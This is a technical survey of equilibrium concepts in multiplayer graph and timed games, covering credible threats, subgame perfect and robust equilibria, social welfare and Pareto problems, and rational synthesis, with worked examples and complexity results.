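The game has an equilibrium that both players value at 1. In the first round, both toss a coin. If both get tails, they have to play again, and B has already risked getting only 1. From then on, A always picks heads while B keeps tossing, which exposes A to the same risk. If A picks tails instead, B sees it and picks "stop" in the next round. Once both have run their risk, they pick different sides and get 2 each. B could guarantee 2 by picking tails if A always picked heads from the start, or by always picking heads if A kept tossing forever.

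In general, the players have to remember who still has to run such a risk. With p players and a game of size S, there are at most (p² + 1) · S sets of players to remember, rather than exponentially many. The size of the transition table limits them, as it limits the sets of suspects. Punishment is harder than with pure strategies, because the members of a coalition must randomise independently. Henzinger and Thejaswini use a recent result that stationary punishing strategies are still enough.

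### A tool for randomised equilibria

PRISM-games, an extension of the probabilistic model checker PRISM, computes equilibria for games with simultaneous moves, chance moves and randomised strategies. The user groups the players into coalitions and gives each coalition a goal, such as a high probability of delivering a message or a low expected energy cost. PRISM-games looks for an equilibrium between the coalitions that maximises the sum of their payoffs. More recent versions can instead look for an equilibrium in which the payoffs are as equal as possible, or compute *correlated equilibria*, in which a shared random signal recommends an action to each coalition.

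If the number of rounds is bounded, PRISM-games works backwards from the last round and solves a small one-round game in every state. If there is no bound, it repeats this calculation until the values barely change, which gives an ε-equilibrium. This method assumes that the play settles with probability 1 whatever the players do, which is close to the assumption behind stopping games.

This procedure does not solve the constrained existence problem, because it chooses the best equilibrium of the one-round game in each state regardless of how the token got there. It can therefore miss an equilibrium in which the players cooperate only because each would switch to a worse equilibrium if the other deviated.

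## What if threats must be credible, or the equilibrium must be good for the group?

In a Nash equilibrium, a player may make a threat that they would be worse off carrying out. Suppose player A can move from v₀ to a sink or to v₁, and player B can move from v₁ to c or d. The sink, c and d each have only a self-loop. A wins by reaching c, and B wins by reaching c or the sink.

If B plans to choose d, A gains nothing by going to v₁. A can then go to the sink, where B wins and A loses, and neither gains by changing strategy alone. This is a Nash equilibrium with payoff (0,1). But if A did go to v₁, B would lose by choosing d and win by choosing c, so A has no reason to believe B's threat to choose d.

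A *subgame perfect equilibrium* is a strategy profile that is a Nash equilibrium after every history, including histories that the profile never produces. The game that remains after a history is a *subgame*, and the states visited earlier still count towards the players' objectives. In the example, B has to choose c at v₁, so A goes to v₁ and both win. The only subgame perfect payoff is (1,1).

Because states already visited count toward the payoff, a threat can become credible once carrying it out can no longer hurt the punisher. If v₀ were also one of B's targets, B would have won before anybody moved, so choosing d would not lower B's payoff. The payoff (0,1) would then be subgame perfect too.

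### Finding the credible threats

An algorithm by Brihaye and Goeminne for finite turn-based reachability games first copies each state once for every set of players who may already have reached their targets. It then labels each copy 0 or 1, where 1 means that the state's owner has to win any equilibrium play that passes through that copy. A play *respects* the labels if the owner of every copy labelled 1 along the play wins.

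All labels start at 0. In each round, a state gets the label 1 if its owner has a move after which the owner wins every play that respects the current labels. The algorithm stops when a round changes no labels. A play is then the outcome of a subgame perfect equilibrium exactly when it respects the final labels.

In the example, v₁ gets the label 1 in the first round because B can move to c. The state v₀ keeps the label 0 because the play from v₁ to d still respects the old labels. In the second round, that play violates the new label of v₁, so moving to v₁ guarantees A a win and v₀ gets the label 1. Only the play through v₁ to c respects both labels.

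With n states and k players, there are at most n·2ᵏ copies. Labels only change from 0 to 1, so there are at most n·2ᵏ rounds. The running time is exponential in the number of players but polynomial in the size of the arena.

### Why credible threats cost nothing extra in timed games

On finite graphs, the constrained existence problem for reachability objectives is NP-complete for Nash equilibria and PSPACE-complete for subgame perfect equilibria. Brihaye and Goeminne prove that in turn-based timed games with reachability objectives, the problem is EXPTIME-complete for subgame perfect equilibria, the same as for Nash equilibria.

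As with Nash equilibria, the number of regions is already exponential, so the extra work still leaves the running time exponential. With 2ᵖ regions and k players, the labelling algorithm works with at most 2^(p+k) copies. Running the known polynomial-space algorithm on the region graph would give only an exponential-space bound, so Brihaye and Goeminne needed an algorithm whose time is exponential only in the number of players. A reduction from countdown games shows that the problem is EXPTIME-hard, as it does for Nash equilibria.

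They also had to show that merging clock values into regions preserves subgame perfect equilibria. Their theorem concerns any turn-based game, finite or infinite, with an equivalence relation on its states that meets three conditions:

- from equivalent states, the players can move to equivalent states;
- equivalent states have the same owner;
- two plays that are equivalent state by state give the same payoffs.

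The game then has a subgame perfect equilibrium with a given payoff if and only if the game with merged states has one.

Players in a timed game might react differently to delays of 0.3 and 0.4, although both lead to the same region. To remove such differences, the proof picks one representative from each class of equivalent histories and makes the players respond to the whole class as they originally responded to the representative. The representative of a history extends the representative of any beginning of that history, so the responses are consistent. If a player could gain by deviating from the new profile after some history, that player could also gain by deviating from the old one after the representative, which is impossible because the old profile is an equilibrium after every history.

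Unlike in the earlier three-player game, merging states here never hides who deviated, because equivalent histories pass through states with the same owners.

Every finite turn-based reachability game has a subgame perfect equilibrium, so by the theorem every turn-based timed reachability game has one too. The result is for games where players can win by stopping time. Brihaye and Goeminne expect their method to accommodate the rule that blames players for stopping time, and to extend to deadlines and parity objectives.

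### More outcomes, and simultaneous moves

With more than two outcomes, even a turn-based game may have no subgame perfect equilibrium. *Subgame Perfection in Graph Games with ω-Recognizable Preference Relations* (Bruyère, Grandmont and colleagues, 2026) recalls an example in which two players take turns. Player 1 can stop the game with result c, and player 2 can stop it with result d. If neither player stops, the result is ℓ. Player 1 prefers d to c and c to ℓ, while player 2 prefers ℓ to d and d to c.

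If player 1 never planned to stop again, player 2 would not stop either, and player 1 would rather stop. So in a subgame perfect equilibrium, player 1 must plan to stop at infinitely many turns. Between any two consecutive turns of this kind, player 2 will stop, because d is better for player 2 than c. But then player 1 would do better to continue at the first of the two turns, so the plan is not an equilibrium.

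Bruyère and colleagues study turn-based games in which automata determine each player's payoff and players may rank payoffs in any way. They replace each game with one between two players, Prover and Challenger. Prover announces payoffs and plays out a candidate equilibrium move by move, and Challenger can make the owner of the current state deviate. Prover must then announce new payoffs that the deviator does not prefer to the old ones, and continue with a play that the remaining players also accept. In the suspect game, by contrast, Eve can ignore everyone but the suspects after a deviation.

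For these games, the constrained problem is EXPTIME-complete for both Nash and subgame perfect equilibria. If the number of payoffs per player is fixed, it becomes PSPACE-complete for Nash equilibria but stays EXPTIME-complete for subgame perfect equilibria, even with three payoffs per player.

When players move simultaneously, a state that nobody visits can rule out every pure subgame perfect equilibrium. Suppose A can choose between a sink where both players win and a game of matching pennies against B. Going to the sink is a Nash equilibrium, but a subgame perfect equilibrium also needs an equilibrium in matching pennies, which has none in pure strategies. A race with guards 0 < x < 1 has the same effect in a timed game.

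For finite concurrent games with temporal-logic goals, the procedure of Fisman, Kupferman and Lustig also covers subgame perfect equilibria, in doubly exponential time. Less is known about simple objectives and timed games. In 2025, Bhaduri listed subgame perfect equilibria as future work for concurrent games with objectives such as reachability and Büchi. Brihaye and Goeminne wrote in 2020 that, to their knowledge, research on multiplayer timed games had studied Nash equilibria but not subgame perfect ones. Their theorem covers only turn-based games, so the complexity remains open when players choose delays simultaneously.

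### Equilibria with many winners

An equilibrium with credible threats can still be bad for the players, since all of them may lose. Bhaduri studies two decision problems about better equilibria in finite concurrent games with pure strategies. The *social welfare* problem is to decide whether some Nash equilibrium has at least v winners. The *Pareto* problem is to decide whether some Nash equilibrium is *Pareto-optimal*, meaning that no play, equilibrium or not, has the same winners and at least one more.

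The table gives the complexity as Bhaduri states it.

| Objective | At least v winners | Pareto-optimal |
|---|---|---|
| Reachability | NP-complete | NP-hard, in Pᴺᴾ |
| Safety | NP-complete | NP-hard, in Pᴺᴾ |
| Büchi | in P | in P |
| Co-Büchi | NP-complete | NP-hard, in Pᴺᴾ |
| Parity | NP-hard, in P∥ᴺᴾ | in Pᴺᴾ |
| Muller | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |

Deciding whether some equilibrium has at least v winners is about as easy as deciding whether some equilibrium makes certain named players win. The guess-and-check algorithms for the second problem, the constrained problem, need only be changed to check that the guessed lasso has at least v winners.

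Büchi objectives need more care, because that algorithm does not guess. Bhaduri tests the set of winners of each complete strongly connected component, but an equilibrium may use only part of a component. For example, B may be able to win by cycling between two states, while every longer cycle that also lets C win passes through a state where A can move to a sink and win. The problem is still in P, because we can solve it by running the earlier search without specifying any winners or losers, then counting the winners in each component that survives.

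#### Comparing sets instead of numbers

Bhaduri's algorithms for the Pareto problem compare numbers of winners, although the definition compares sets of winners. Suppose A chooses between x, where only A wins, and y, where only B and C win. Going to x is a Pareto-optimal equilibrium, because there is no play where A and another player both win. The algorithms reject it because y has two winners.

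A correct algorithm can check, for each loser, whether some play lets that player win together with all the current winners. This check takes polynomial time for safety, co-Büchi and parity objectives, so the guess-and-check algorithms can include it and stay within the bounds in the table. For Büchi objectives, the algorithm only needs to test the components whose set of winners is not strictly contained in that of another component. For reachability objectives, the check is NP-hard, so this method does not prove the Pᴺᴾ bound.

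The hardness proofs for the Pareto problem also have a gap. The proofs for reachability, safety and co-Büchi objectives use a game in which one player makes every move and always wins. Every play is then an equilibrium outcome, so a Pareto-optimal equilibrium exists whether or not the formula is satisfiable. The proof for Muller objectives fails for a similar reason.

Adding a branch makes the proof work for reachability. Player A first chooses between the formula game, where A always wins, and a state q. At q, player B chooses between y, where A and all the clause players win, and b, where only B wins. Neither y nor b is an equilibrium outcome, since B would switch from y to b, and A would switch from b to the formula game. But y Pareto-dominates any play of the formula game in which a clause player loses, so a Pareto-optimal equilibrium exists exactly when A can satisfy all the clauses.

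### When groups deviate

A Nash equilibrium protects against one deviator at a time, but one person may control both a laptop and a phone on the same network. Punishment can also harm bystanders, so that one faulty device blocks a protocol for everybody. Brenguier (2013), in *Robust Equilibria in Mean-Payoff Games*, addresses both problems. A strategy profile is

- *k-resilient* if no group of k players can change strategies together so that one of its members gains;
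- *(t,r)-immune* if no group of t players can lower anybody else's payoff by more than r.

A *(k,t,r)-robust* equilibrium has both properties. A Nash equilibrium is the case k = 1, t = 0.

Brenguier's example is a server that sends files to clients and keeps a table with two slots for connections. If the server looks at the second slot only when the first is empty, a client can reconnect right after each download, keep the first slot and never wait. The other client could do the same, so no strategy profile is even 1-resilient. Of the designs he compares, the most promising checks both slots in every round and does not give the second slot to a client that already has the first.

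For pure strategies, Brenguier uses the deviator game, where Adam picks the joint move that the players actually make. Everyone whose action differs from Eve's proposal joins the set D of deviators and never leaves it. The resilience condition depends on the size of D:

- with more than k deviators, Eve has nothing to prove;
- with exactly k, none of them may gain;
- with fewer than k, no player at all may gain, because anybody could still join the group.

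There can be exponentially many sets D, but with m players at most m + 1 of them occur along one play. An algorithm can therefore solve the part of the game that belongs to one set at a time and call itself for the larger sets. For long-run average payoffs, this uses polynomial space, and the problem is PSPACE-complete.

The problem is undecidable if strategies may use both randomness and memory, because it includes the three-player Nash equilibrium problem, which is undecidable. For stationary randomised strategies, Brenguier again writes a system of polynomial inequalities, but with a condition for every group. The system can be exponentially large, so the resulting algorithm uses exponential space.

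*Secure equilibria* instead rule out deviations by which a single player harms others without lowering its own payoff. *Complexity of the Existence of Constrained Secure Equilibria in Multi-Player Games* (Mizuno, Takata and Seki, 2025) studies the constrained existence problem for these equilibria in turn-based games.

### A system that wins in every equilibrium

The designer of a system may control only one player and have no say in which equilibrium the others play. In *rational synthesis*, the system commits to a strategy, and the other players then play a Nash equilibrium among themselves. The cooperative problem is to decide whether the system has a strategy that wins in *some* such equilibrium. This is a case of the constrained problem, because a winning system cannot gain by deviating. The non-cooperative problem is to decide whether the system has a strategy that wins in *every* such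 equilibrium.

For the second problem, *The complexity of rational synthesis for concurrent games* (Condurache, Oualhadj and Troquard, 2017) adapts the suspect game by reversing the roles, so that Adam produces plays and Eve has to show that any play in which the system loses is not an equilibrium outcome. All players see the actions. Each round has four steps.

1. Eve chooses the system's action.
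2. Adam chooses actions for all the other players.
3. Eve may propose a different action for some of them, as the start of a profitable deviation.
4. Adam either keeps his choice or lets a deviation happen.

If Adam keeps his choice, the player who could have deviated joins a set D. If he lets the deviation happen, that player joins a set W, and from then on Eve also chooses that player's actions in step 1. If Adam later overrules her choice for that player, the player moves from W to D. Eve wins if both of these hold: every player who stays in W wins, and either the system wins or some player in D loses. A loss by a player in D shows that the play was not an equilibrium outcome.

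W and D change only a limited number of times, and Adam and Eve can stop at the first repeated position. Plays therefore have polynomial length for reachability, safety, Büchi and co-Büchi objectives, which gives the polynomial-space bound mentioned earlier. Muller objectives take exponential time, or polynomial space if the number of players is fixed.

The correctness proof has a gap when two of the other players move simultaneously. Eve has to find a deviation that wins *whatever* the others do, but an equilibrium is ruled out if every fixed plan of the others has *some* profitable reply. The proof treats these conditions as equivalent, but they differ in matching pennies.

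Suppose player 2 first chooses between g, where the system and player 2 win, and handing the move to player 1. Player 1 then chooses between a sink, where only player 2 wins, and matching pennies against player 2, where the system always loses. The only equilibrium outcome is g, so the system wins in every equilibrium. The sink is not an equilibrium outcome because player 1 could switch to matching pennies and beat any fixed choice by player 2. But if Adam plays to the sink, Eve loses, because no deviation by player 1 wins against every choice by player 2.

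A win for Eve therefore still guarantees a solution, but one may exist even if she loses. The method is exact if at most one player besides the system has a choice in each state, because the game is then turn-based once the system commits to a strategy. Condurache and colleagues suggest the same restriction because it ensures that the other players always have an equilibrium. Without it, the system can solve the non-cooperative problem by choosing a strategy that leaves them with none.

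*The Non-Cooperative Rational Synthesis Problem for Subgame Perfect Equilibria and omega-regular Objectives* (2024) studies this problem when the other players' threats must also be credible.
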